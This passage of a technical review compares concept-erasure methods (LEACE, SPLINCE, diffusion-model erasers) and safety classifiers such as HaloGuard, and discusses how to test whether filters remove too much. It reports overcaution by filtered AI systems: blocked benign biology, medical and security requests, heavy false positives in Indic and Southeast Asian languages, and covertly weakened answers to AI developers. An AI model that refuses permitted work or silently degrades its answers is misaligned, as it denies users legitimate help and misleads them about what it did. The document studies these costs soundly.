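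Choosing the smallest change preserved much more of the representation. In an experiment on erasing part of speech, which had 18 classes such as noun and verb, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions from BERT, an early language model, and still left some of the concept behind. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. On the biographies, INLP lowered the accuracy of profession prediction from 80.9% to 75.2%, and LEACE lowered it from 79.3% to 77.3% in a similar set-up.

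A comparison with spectral attribute removal (SAL) isolates the effect better, because SAL gives the same guarantee as LEACE without adjusting for correlations in the data. Removing part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Most of the gap between 1.73 and 3.24 is probably damage that a general preservation term avoids without anyone having to specify a capability to preserve.

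### What it costs to name a task

Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in one version of their paper), minimises distortion, the average squared change, as LEACE does, but under both constraints given earlier. The constraint P · Cov(x, z) = 0 removes the concept z, and P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y) preserves the task y.

Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, so whitening changes nothing. The concept's direction, Cov(x, z), is (1, 0), and the task's direction, Cov(x, y), is (0.6, 0.8).

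LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The task's direction becomes (0, 0.8), which keeps 64% of its squared length. The average squared change is 1, the variance of the first coordinate.

SPLINCE uses the matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1). This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 0), which removes the concept. It sends (0.6, 0.8) to (0.75 × 0.8, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8), which preserves the whole task signal. The distortion is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between this matrix and the identity matrix, which is 1² + 0.75² = 1.5625.

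More generally, if the angle between the two directions is θ, the task's direction is (cos θ, sin θ). The matrix then needs cos θ / sin θ where the example has 0.75, and the distortion is

1 + cos²θ / sin²θ = 1 / sin²θ.

LEACE keeps a share sin²θ of the squared task signal, so SPLINCE's distortion is one divided by the share that LEACE would have kept.

| Angle between concept and task | Task signal LEACE keeps (squared) | Distortion with SPLINCE |
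|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 1 |
| 53° (the example) | 64% | 1.56 |
| 30° | 25% | 4 |
| 10° | 3% | 33 |

As the angle shrinks towards zero, the distortion grows without limit. A retain target therefore adds no distortion when the task is unrelated to the concept, and adds the most when the two are so close that LEACE would have destroyed the task.

In this example, the signal that SPLINCE preserves comes entirely from x₂. SPLINCE turns the vector (x₁, x₂) into (0.75x₂, x₂), and LEACE turns it into (0, x₂), so neither keeps anything that only x₁ contained. SPLINCE copies part of x₂ into the first coordinate so that the result points in the task's original direction, which a later layer of the network may use. If that layer has the weights (0.6, 0.8), it computes 0.8x₂ after LEACE and 1.25x₂ after SPLINCE, which is larger but contains no more information about the task.

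### SPLINCE on language models

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on Llama models with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", where the next word might be "he" or "she". Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for plumber, and a factual score, which is high for waiter and low for waitress. They wanted to remove the effect of the stereotype and keep the effect of the fact. They fitted each eraser on 219 professions and tested it on 101 others.

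The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in a score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means the score has no effect.

| Model | Stereotype: original, LEACE, SPLINCE | Fact: original, LEACE, SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 0.85, 0.79 | 15.71, 12.14, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 0.88, 0.81 | 20.20, 16.32, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 0.88, 0.82 | 19.02, 7.68, 13.43 |

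Both methods nearly eliminated the stereotype, and SPLINCE retained more of the factual effect in every model. But SPLINCE also changed the size of that effect. In the two Llama 2 models, the factual effect grew by more than half. In Llama 3 it fell by almost a third, though the paper describes it as increased or preserved. When the team applied SPLINCE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual effect reached 78.17, about five times its original size.

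The overshoot matches the two-coordinate example, where the later layer's response to x₂ rose from 0.8 to 1.25. A similar exaggeration appeared when Holstege and colleagues erased smiling from photographs of faces while preserving whether the person wore glasses. The edited images were darker around the eyes of people with glasses and lighter around the eyes of people without. SPLINCE preserves a covariance exactly, but it can still change the model's behaviour, so a developer who cares about that behaviour has to measure it.

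SPLINCE's advantage over LEACE depends on how strongly the concept and the task are associated. The team built versions of the biographies dataset that varied how strongly being a professor was associated with being male. When the two matched in 90% of cases, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%. If the simple geometry of the example applied, keeping all of the covariance would multiply the distortion by about 14. SPLINCE was more accurate than the other methods under these strong associations.

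On the full dataset, with all 28 professions and a weaker link to gender, naming the professions to preserve added almost nothing. Without retraining after the edit, accuracy was 81.31% for the original model, 81.07% with LEACE, 81.11% with SPLINCE and 78.35% with SAL. The general preservation term accounted for nearly all of the gain over SAL.

More complex tasks can be harder to protect. In a test of identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to, with 40 professions to preserve, SPLINCE beat the other methods in two of three Llama models. Applying it to more layers lowered accuracy, possibly because preserving 40 professions takes up many directions.

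### Retraining can cancel the benefit

Developers often train a new classifier on the edited vectors. Holstege and colleagues prove that if this classifier is linear and trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), LEACE and SPLINCE lead to exactly the same predictions. Both methods remove the same direction and differ only in how they map what remains, and a retrained linear model can undo that difference.

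In the two-coordinate example, a new classifier can compute x₂ with the weights (0, 1) after LEACE and (0.48, 0.64) after SPLINCE. The second pair has a length of 0.8 instead of 1. A penalty on large weights therefore penalises the task signal less after SPLINCE, which explains how the method can still help when training is regularised. On the biographies data, the difference between the methods disappeared as the researchers weakened the penalty.

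Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, independently compared both methods on four datasets and found little benefit. One dataset was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds regardless of the background. The table gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of task and concept, such as water birds on land.

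| Method | Waterbirds | Biographies | DIAL-Mention | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.54% | 78.77% | 39.20% | 53.29% |
| LEACE | 13.71% | 59.47% | 50.45% | 52.59% |
| SPLINCE | 13.71% | 58.98% | 50.45% | 52.59% |
| Obliviator | 18.68% | 58.18% | 50.56% | 52.56% |
| TCR, then LEACE | 74.45% | 81.61% | 58.04% | 60.58% |

SPLINCE matched LEACE on three datasets and was slightly worse on the fourth. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a nonlinear method with an explicit retain target. Its training minimises the edited vector's statistical dependence on the concept minus its dependence on the task. Obliviator did clearly better than LEACE only on Waterbirds. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete erasure, so a designer who switches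 to one may also lose the proof of erasure that linear methods provide.

Pont and Garth's own method, TCR, did much better. Before erasure, it transforms the vectors so that removing the concept also removes less task information. This requires task labels, so TCR too has an explicit retain target, but its target affects what the eraser removes as well as the position of what remains. Some of the gain may have little to do with erasure, since the result on Waterbirds was 18 points above the original model's. Even so, SPLINCE's poor results here are better evidence against how it uses task labels than against the usefulness of task labels.

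### A concept that remains readable within groups

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that hiding gender across a whole dataset doesn't hide it among nurses alone, so they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. LEACE's results showed a sign of the same problem. The edit reduced the difference in how often a classifier recognised men and women in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but the difference rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors.

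In November 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proved that some of this is unavoidable. Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, and 20% of those without one do. Suppose also that a score from the representation averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. The score then averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for those without, so a linear classifier can use it to guess who has a tube.

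An eraser that hides the tube from every linear classifier must give patients with and without a tube the same average score. If the score still differs by one point between the diagnoses, both among patients with a tube and among those without, the eraser has to lower the scores of patients with a tube by 0.6 relative to others with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can then use the score to guess whether the patient has a tube.

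The general argument splits the covariance into two parts:

Cov(x, z) = (average covariance within the task groups) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of cases that are positive for the task, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with the concept in the positive and negative groups, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average vectors. Global erasure makes the left side zero. If the task and the concept are associated and the task groups still have different averages, the last term isn't zero, so the first term on the right can't be zero either. SPLINCE always keeps the difference between the averages, so it leaves some of the concept readable within groups whenever the task and the concept are associated. LEACE has the same problem whenever it keeps any of that difference.

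The team tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive concept was the presence of a chest tube. They also proposed a variant, TC-LEACE, which removes the concept only within each diagnosis and leaves whatever the diagnosis reveals about it. The table gives the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

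| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, while TC-LEACE reduced it by 0.042 and gave nearly the same protection within each diagnosis. Much of the loss under LEACE came from hiding a link that anyone who knew the diagnosis could infer anyway. With retrained linear classifiers, SPLINCE's results were within 0.009 of LEACE's.

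Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE stopped a determined attacker, whose score of 0.77 was far above guessing. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, TC-LEACE reduced the damage mainly where the task and concept were closely linked. Over all pairs, the reduction did not pass the statistical test the team had fixed in advance.

A designer who names the task therefore also has to decide whether the filter should hide the concept from everyone or hide only what the task doesn't already reveal. The first option reduces task performance more. The second leaves some of the concept in place by design, which might be acceptable for a patient's records but not for weapons knowledge.

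### Four objectives for image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image x for a given prompt. Developers use concept erasure to stop these models from producing sexual images, depicting real people or imitating a living artist's style.

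*MidSteer* (2026) treats this as the covariance problem above and removes the linear trace of a concept with the smallest possible change. Most methods instead retrain part of the network or rewrite some of its weights. In the simplified formulas below, ε is the edited network's noise estimate, ε₀ is the original network's, and ε₀(x) is the original network's estimate without a prompt. c is the unwanted concept and s is its substitute.

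- **Erased Stable Diffusion** (ESD), from 2023, names only the unwanted concept. It trains ε(x, c) to match ε₀(x) − η[ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)]. The bracket is the direction in which the prompt normally pushes the image, and η sets how far the edited model goes the opposite way.
- **Concept ablation**, also from 2023, minimises ‖ε(x, c) − ε₀(x, s)‖². With "Grumpy Cat" as c and "cat" as s, a request for the famous cat produces an ordinary one.
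- **Unified Concept Editing** (UCE), from 2024, adds a list of concepts k to preserve. It rewrites the matrices W that connect the prompt to the image by minimising Σ‖Wc − W₀s‖² + Σ‖Wk − W₀k‖², where W₀ is the original matrix. The solution is a formula, so no training is necessary.
- **Adversarial preservation**, which Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, proposed, searches for the concept a that the edit is damaging most. It minimises ‖ε(x, c) − ε₀(x, s)‖² + λ · maxₐ ‖ε(x, a) − ε₀(x, a)‖².

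ESD comes closest to specifying only the harm. A substitute specifies what the model should draw in place of the unwanted concept, but it doesn't protect anything else. UCE's list of concepts to preserve is an explicit retain target. Adversarial preservation is harder to classify, because it protects particular concepts that nobody has named.

UCE's list has a drawback similar to SPLINCE's. Suppose the designer erases one concept and preserves one other, and the angle between their vectors is θ. The smallest change to W₀ that satisfies both terms exactly is 1/sin²θ times as large (in squared size) as the smallest change that only erases the first concept. Preserving a concept very close to the erased one therefore requires a larger edit, which can affect concepts that are not on the list.

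*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) makes the opposite compromise. Before projecting out the unwanted directions, it subtracts any component they have along the directions to keep. If the unwanted direction is (1, 0) and the one to keep is (0.6, 0.8), it projects out (0.8, −0.6). This leaves the direction to keep unchanged and the distortion at 1, but the unwanted direction becomes (0.36, 0.48), which is 60% of its original length. As the two directions align, SPLINCE's distortion grows without bound, whereas this method gradually stops erasing.

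### Measured damage to related concepts

Two benchmarks measured the side effects of several of these methods. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which covers more than 100 concepts and tests those close to the erased one. For example, after "cat" is erased, the model is prompted for tigers and cheetahs. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEE, which has 5,056 prompts about everyday objects with different sizes, colours and materials. Its preservation test covers every concept except the erased one and its variants, so it mixes close neighbours with distant objects.

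The table shows how often an automatic classifier recognised the requested concept in the image. MACE and AdvUnlearn are two further methods. AdvUnlearn trains against prompts designed to bring the concept back and uses everyday image captions as its retain set.

| Method | SEE: erased | SEE: all others | EraseBench objects: erased | Similar objects | EraseBench artists: erased | Similar artists |
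|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 24.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 41.8% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |

UCE preserved the most in every comparison. For objects in EraseBench it also erased the least, which could account for the difference. The other results are more favourable. On SEE it beat ESD at both erasing and preserving, and for artists it erased about as much as MACE while keeping 12 points more of the similar styles. (MACE was better at removing paraphrases of the artists' names.)

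This is still weak evidence for lists of concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues used each method's default retain set instead of writing a list for each erased concept. UCE also edits fewer weights than a method that retrains the network, so its results might be due as much to the smaller edit as to the list. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about substitutes, because EraseBench used an empty prompt as the substitute wherever a method needed one.

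AdvUnlearn's results for artists are more informative about general preservation. Everyday captions presumably mention few painters, and the model lost more than half its accuracy on styles similar to the erased one. In one EraseBench example, erasing Bosch damaged the style of Altdorfer, another Renaissance painter. Erasing "koala" left several models unable to draw a tree kangaroo properly.

Saha and colleagues found that erasing a concept did more damage to concepts closer to it. Erasing "red car", for instance, affected red buses. When a broad category such as "vehicle" was erased, the same models could still generate its members, and did so in more than 80% of cases for six categories. The erased object's attributes could also move to other objects. With "couch" erased, a request for a blue couch and a potted plant might produce a blue plant.

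The developers of newer methods report smaller side effects, mostly on their own tests. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes erasing up to 100 celebrities with minimal damage to others. Generating other celebrities is at least an adjacent capability, so this is a more demanding check than drawing everyday scenes. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a method called CARE erased Snoopy while keeping images of Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and other retained concepts closer to the originals than an earlier method did. When Mickey was also a target, CARE erased him less completely.

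The choice of control concepts matters as much as the metric. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) erased each of 13 concepts in turn and used the other 12 as controls, testing, for example, whether erasing Van Gogh also damages the concepts of churches and Picasso. Gradient ascent, which also did badly in unlearning, was one of the two methods that interfered most with the controls. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports damage within the erased concept's domain separately from damage on 5,000 everyday captions, so a good general score can't hide damage to related concepts.

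### Choosing what to protect, or searching for it

Bui and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the retain target, because they varied the concept to preserve while keeping the erasure goal the same. When they erased an object, preserving a fixed related concept such as "road" maintained the model's other abilities better than preserving a neutral one. When they erased nudity, preserving "person" worked much better than preserving a neutral concept. A single well-chosen word, which took almost no effort to write, was a useful retain target.

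They then automated the choice of which concept to protect. Checking every possible concept after each training step would take too much computation, so their method starts from the vector for the erased concept, such as "garbage truck", and adjusts it in whatever direction increases the damage. Training then protects the resulting concept, and the search repeats as the model changes.

Searching for concepts to protect can find ones that a designer would be unlikely to list as neighbours of the erased concept. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how erasing "English Springer", a breed of dog, affected other concepts. As a designer would expect, the erasure damaged closely related concepts and left most unrelated ones unharmed. But it also damaged two unrelated concepts, "bell cote" and "oboe". The original model had drawn these two correctly only about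 60% of the time, compared with almost always for the others, so they were probably already fragile.

This is some of the better evidence against the strong form of the claim, since the designer can protect adjacent concepts without naming them. But the search needs limits, because the concepts that an edit damages most include close synonyms of the one it is meant to remove. If the designer erases "cat" and the search picks "kitten", training will protect what the filter should remove, unless somebody has decided beforehand which words count as the same concept.

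## The work of specifying what must be kept

Designers have described what a filter should keep with anything from one word to 130,000 documents. The table shows what they supplied for eight filters.

| Filter | What it targets | Description of what to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Image eraser (Bui and colleagues) | Nudity | The word "person" |
| SPLINCE | Gender | A profession label for each biography |
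| RA² | Dangerous biology and security | As few as 25 WikiText passages, with no capability named |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Chemical weapons | About 40 topics in harmless chemistry, plus harmless topics outside it |
| Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026 | Dangerous biology | Rules rewritten over several weeks, with comments from experts |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 29 subjects, from fraud to terrorism | 17 files on harmless subjects, plus a harmless part in each of 29 files on harm |
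| *Opt-Out* | 20 entities | 90,954 retain samples |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Pathogen knowledge | 130,667 harmless documents among 198,184 labelled ones |

These quantities are hard to compare, because someone can write down a topic in a minute but may need an expert to label a document. Teams rarely report hours of expert time, the figure a developer would most need to plan a budget. Anthropic reports how long its rewrite took but not how many people worked on it. The filters with the shortest descriptions mostly have a narrow job or use labels that already existed. HaloGuard needs a longer description because it has to judge any request a user might type.

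### HaloGuard's rule files

*HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, classifies requests before they reach the main model. Its team wrote 46 rule files, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on harmless ones such as programming and daily life. They divided these into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories, and finalized the rules before generating any training data.

Each file on harm describes the forbidden behaviour and names legitimate uses close to it. Its risk tier determines how broad the harmless part should be, which is narrow for chemical and biological weapons and broad for drugs and fraud.

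For each harmful subcategory, the team listed the words it shares with innocent requests and the innocent uses a classifier would most easily confuse with it. For example, the violence file has an entry on choosing flammable substances for arson. The shared words include "pour pattern" and "ignition point", and the innocent uses include analysing a fire investigation report and lighting a campfire. The file has 17 harmful subcategories and 15 harmless ones that the classifier should let through.

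Each harmful subcategory has a benign counterpart, which the team calls a "mirror". Each mirror takes one of nine fixed angles, such as historical, clinical or statistical, and names four to six real statutes, court cases, datasets or incidents. It ends with an instruction not to provide operational detail. The software reports an error if a mirror is missing. A search-based check found mistakes in about 3% of the citations.

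If the other files have the same proportions as the violence file, there are about 1,300 harmful subcategories, and the mirrors name between 5,000 and 8,000 real items. The team doesn't report who wrote the files or how long they took, but checking that many items is a lot of work even with software.

Language models turned the rules into about 1.26 million training examples. Of these, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are harmless requests on everyday subjects. The second group trains the filter not to block questions about subjects such as malware defence, and the third trains it not to block ordinary requests because of an odd format or a stray word. Training the smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, took only eight hours on two graphics processors, so most of the effort probably went into the rules and the data.

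### What the rule files gained

Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model flagged 4.3% of safe requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Its average F1 score was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best other open classifier in the comparison. The figures for the larger, 4-billion-parameter model are inconsistent. One set has a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, and another has 3.5% and 9.6%.

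These results don't show how much the description of benign uses helped. The team didn't train a version without the mirrors or the harmless files, and they don't give false-positive rates for the other classifiers. HaloGuard also had a newer base model than some competitors and different training data. The team borrowed phrasing and difficult examples from the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat, and the tests included other portions of the same collections. The larger model's biggest leads over the best competitor were on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuard (7.3 points), and training on similarly styled prompts may explain part of those leads. Sharma and colleagues' experiment, which removed the harmless categories from Constitutional Classifiers, is much better evidence that describing benign uses helps.

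Most of the remaining false positives are HaloGuard's own mistakes. The team reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and attributed only 3% of the false alarms to labeling errors in the benchmark.

### Benign uses missing from the list

An early version of HaloGuard had harmful training examples in many languages but no matching translations of the harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Adding harmless English examples on more subjects would not have fixed this, because the training data lacked harmless examples in the other languages.

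The team then also translated harmless examples, covering 46 languages in all. In their multilingual test, the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of safe requests in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The results table gives 22.1% for English, but the text gives 4.3%, the figure from the seven benchmarks.

The team attribute the problem partly to a small share of harmful examples in those two groups, but their own counts don't support this. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data but only 25.4% of the data in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the false-positive rate was much lower, at 22.5%. More than 70% of the Indic examples were harmless, but that didn't prevent over-blocking. The quality of the translations may matter more, but the team didn't test that separately.

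### Retain data that contains the harm

HaloGuard's benign examples are deliberately close to harmful ones, and the language model that wrote them sometimes included operational detail. Training on such examples teaches the classifier to label dangerous content as safe. The team added a check that rejects or rewrites them, and if the problem recurs under one rule file, they take it as a sign that the rules or the generation prompt need correcting. They don't report how many examples had this problem or how many got past the check.

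In unlearning, the same mistake would directly preserve the dangerous knowledge. The closest thing to a documented case is the WMDP relearning experiment on computing text, but published descriptions of that experiment conflict.

Researchers know more about errors in forget sets than in retain sets. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid random tokens in the WMDP forget texts before applying RMU or NPO to Zephyr-7B. Forgetting was largely unaffected until they hid more than about 30% of the tokens. Having a language model paraphrase the texts also made little difference. They suggest that the important terms still drive the forgetting when the wording changes.

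The retain set stayed unchanged throughout, so a designer can't assume that it tolerates errors as well as the forget set does, and it could easily tolerate fewer. A pathogen paper with missing words is still about pathogens, but a dangerous protocol in the retain set works against the filter's purpose.

### Benign data the designer cannot use

A filter could plausibly remove too much because privacy or the law kept its designer from using the right benign data, but there seems to be no public account of this happening.

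Privacy does affect what developers can collect, though. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a system for businesses that stores customers' data in the customers' own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to them. If a classifier wrongly blocks a hospital's requests under this system, Anthropic may not be able to train on those requests unless the hospital shares them.

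### Whose uses count

The people who write the rules also decide which requests count as errors. HaloGuard's team reviewed requests that benchmarks had labelled harmful but its classifier had passed. Using its own rules, the team concluded that the label was wrong in 77% of cases, which lowered the smaller model's estimated miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Some of the corrections are easy to accept, such as treating "Tell me a joke about men" as safe. In another, the team judged a request about how to "stalk" someone's Facebook photos safe because the photos were public, though the person in them might disagree. The 3.1% therefore partly measures how well the classifier's labels match its designers' judgments.

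Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with AI development, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users whose biology requests were blocked received a notice, but AI developers could get a deliberately weakened answer without being told. Critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. Hiding the restriction also makes mistakes harder to correct, since a researcher who gets a poor answer has no reason to suspect a filter.

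A filter can also serve the company's own interests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 openly passed certain requests to a weaker model, including some related to distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because someone could release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. Preventing copies also protects Anthropic's business, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the filter covers more than safety requires.

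Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns businesses that they depend on these safeguards but don't operate them. A customer can complain that a benign use is missing from the list but can't add it.

### Having a model write the retain data

A designer can reduce the writing by asking a language model what is close to the subject to be removed. The unlearning method of Li, Zhang and colleagues needs only a name or a short description from the user:

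1. The model answers questions about the person several times, and the method keeps the associations that recur often enough.
2. The model then answers questions about each association, with the original person still in the prompt. This produces a map of linked facts, weighted by how often the model brings them up together.
3. The method follows paths through the map, favouring the strongest links, and turns them into forget questions and neighbour questions.

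This requires neither the original training data nor Wikipedia. The table compares it with two datasets whose creators used Wikipedia and outside help from people or other models. The scores are for Llama-2-7B after unlearning public figures with GradDiff.

| Source of the training questions | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| The model itself | 48.6% | 58.4% |
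| ELUDe | 50.4% | 58.1% |
| RWKU | 52.6% | 64.5% |

The model's own questions worked about as well as ELUDe's. RWKU's questions preserved six points more of the neighbouring knowledge, but also left four points more of the knowledge to be forgotten. Switching from GradDiff to NPO with the model's own questions made forgetting much stronger, but the score on neighbouring knowledge fell to 40.4%. A designer who automates the list of knowledge to keep can therefore still lose much of that knowledge.

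The method also doesn't check whether the generated facts are correct, and it finds only neighbours that the model readily generates. Li, Zhang and colleagues expected sparse maps for the fictitious authors in TOFU, because a model contains little information about them. A pathogen filter built this way might similarly miss an obscure veterinary vaccine.

HaloGuard's team ran into other problems with generated data. Language models typically refused to translate between 5% and 20% of the harmful examples in each language, and one refusal in Swahili ended up in the data as a harmless request. Generated requests were also too polished, so the team imitated the tone and length of real ones. In a trial with Amharic, a model checking translations of harmful requests rejected 29 of 30, although manual review and a separate automatic check found the translations accurate. People who know the language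 or the subject may still have to inspect the results.

### Adding categories after mistakes

Like Sharma and colleagues, HaloGuard's team added benign material in response to mistakes. The training sources include 7,685 counterexamples meant to correct false positives, and the detailed subcategories help the team find which rule caused a mistake.

HaloGuard's weekly red-teaming is more one-sided. Outsiders spend four days attacking the classifier, then the team spends three days retraining it on the successful attacks. Contributors earn rewards for finding harm the classifier missed, but the published protocol has no equivalent reward for finding benign requests it blocked. Repeated cycles could make the classifier too strict unless the team adds benign examples at the same rate.

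Fable 5's narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after the model's launch. Anthropic says waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Launching without them gave users in other fields earlier access but left biology users with the broader classifier until the update. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained of blocked benign requests during this period and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

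This approach suits guardrails much better than pretraining data filters, whose mistakes are so expensive to correct.

### Giving vetted users a less filtered system

Checking who users are can help where a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same request. In terms of probability,

odds of harm after reading the request = odds of harm for this user × p_harm(request) / p_benign(request).

The last ratio is the same for both people, but vetting can lower the first factor on the right for the researcher. The developer can then allow the request for approved users and keep blocking it for everyone else.

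Anthropic has built its strongest models around this distinction. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

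The general version has blocked a good deal of legitimate work. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, its safeguards still redirected penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a system), exploit writing, and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. They also redirected research and development in the life sciences. In August, Anthropic had said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

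On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, Anthropic reports a score of 55.8% for Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Since the models differ only in their safeguards, blocking probably explains most of the gap, although scores also vary between runs. Fable scored lower even though a weaker model took over the redirected tasks.

Vetted access reduces the need for a finer general filter, but the developer still needs a second set of rules for what approved users may do and a procedure for deciding who qualifies. Life scientists in Anthropic's programme, for example, get safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards on other subjects stay in place.

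That procedure can leave out people with legitimate needs. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to certain US organisations. Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after export controls were lifted.

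Forrester argues that Mythos 5's approval requirement and high price widened the gap between organisations with and without advanced security tools. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same, so approval is the more specific obstacle. A student or independent security researcher who can't join a verification programme still depends on the general filter's list of benign uses.

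## Testing whether a filter removed too much

Tests for whether a filter removed too much compare what a system can do with and without the filter. The same tests therefore work even if the designer's description of what to keep is wrong, incomplete or missing.

### The procedure

1. **Set up an unfiltered baseline with the same budget.** For a data filter, this is a model trained on the same number of tokens, as in the experiments of O'Brien and colleagues. For unlearning or concept erasure, it is the original model. For a guardrail, it is the same model with the classifier switched off. The prompts and the scoring must match too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting a model's answers, and its measured accuracy in mathematics went from 23.2% to 56.6%.
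2. **Test far from the harm.** For a pathogen filter, this could mean law or French. A loss here points to general damage.
3. **Test next to the harm.** Use benign knowledge that shares facts or methods with it, and report each subject and level separately.
4. **Test benign prompts that mention the harm.** These include safe requests with alarming words and, as in the tests of RA², ordinary questions that follow a dangerous one.
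5. **Test real users' requests.** Take a random sample, then a larger one from the groups most likely to lose something, and ask people in the field to judge whatever the filter blocked.

A filter that rarely refuses ordinary questions can still refuse safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. The same defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

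At every step, the developer should count refusals separately from wrong answers. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It scored 79.7% when refusals were counted as errors, about 15 points below two older Claude models and GPT-5. But it refused 17.4% of the questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. The questions it answered may have been easier than average, so this doesn't prove that it knew more than the other models. Still, a developer who saw only the 79.7% might have looked for missing medical knowledge when the problem was blocked questions.

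The fifth step can take thousands of requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes. The system refused none of 288 legitimate research requests, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its true refusal rate for such requests is still 1.03%. After n legitimate requests without a refusal, this limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a filter blocks fewer than 0.1% of a group's legitimate requests takes about 3,000 such requests.

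### The choice of an adjacent test

Choosing the subjects for the third step means specifying a retain target. O'Brien and colleagues used 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects as their far test, and high-school and college biology as their adjacent test. Neither test included virology or medical genetics, so a filter could remove both subjects entirely and still pass.

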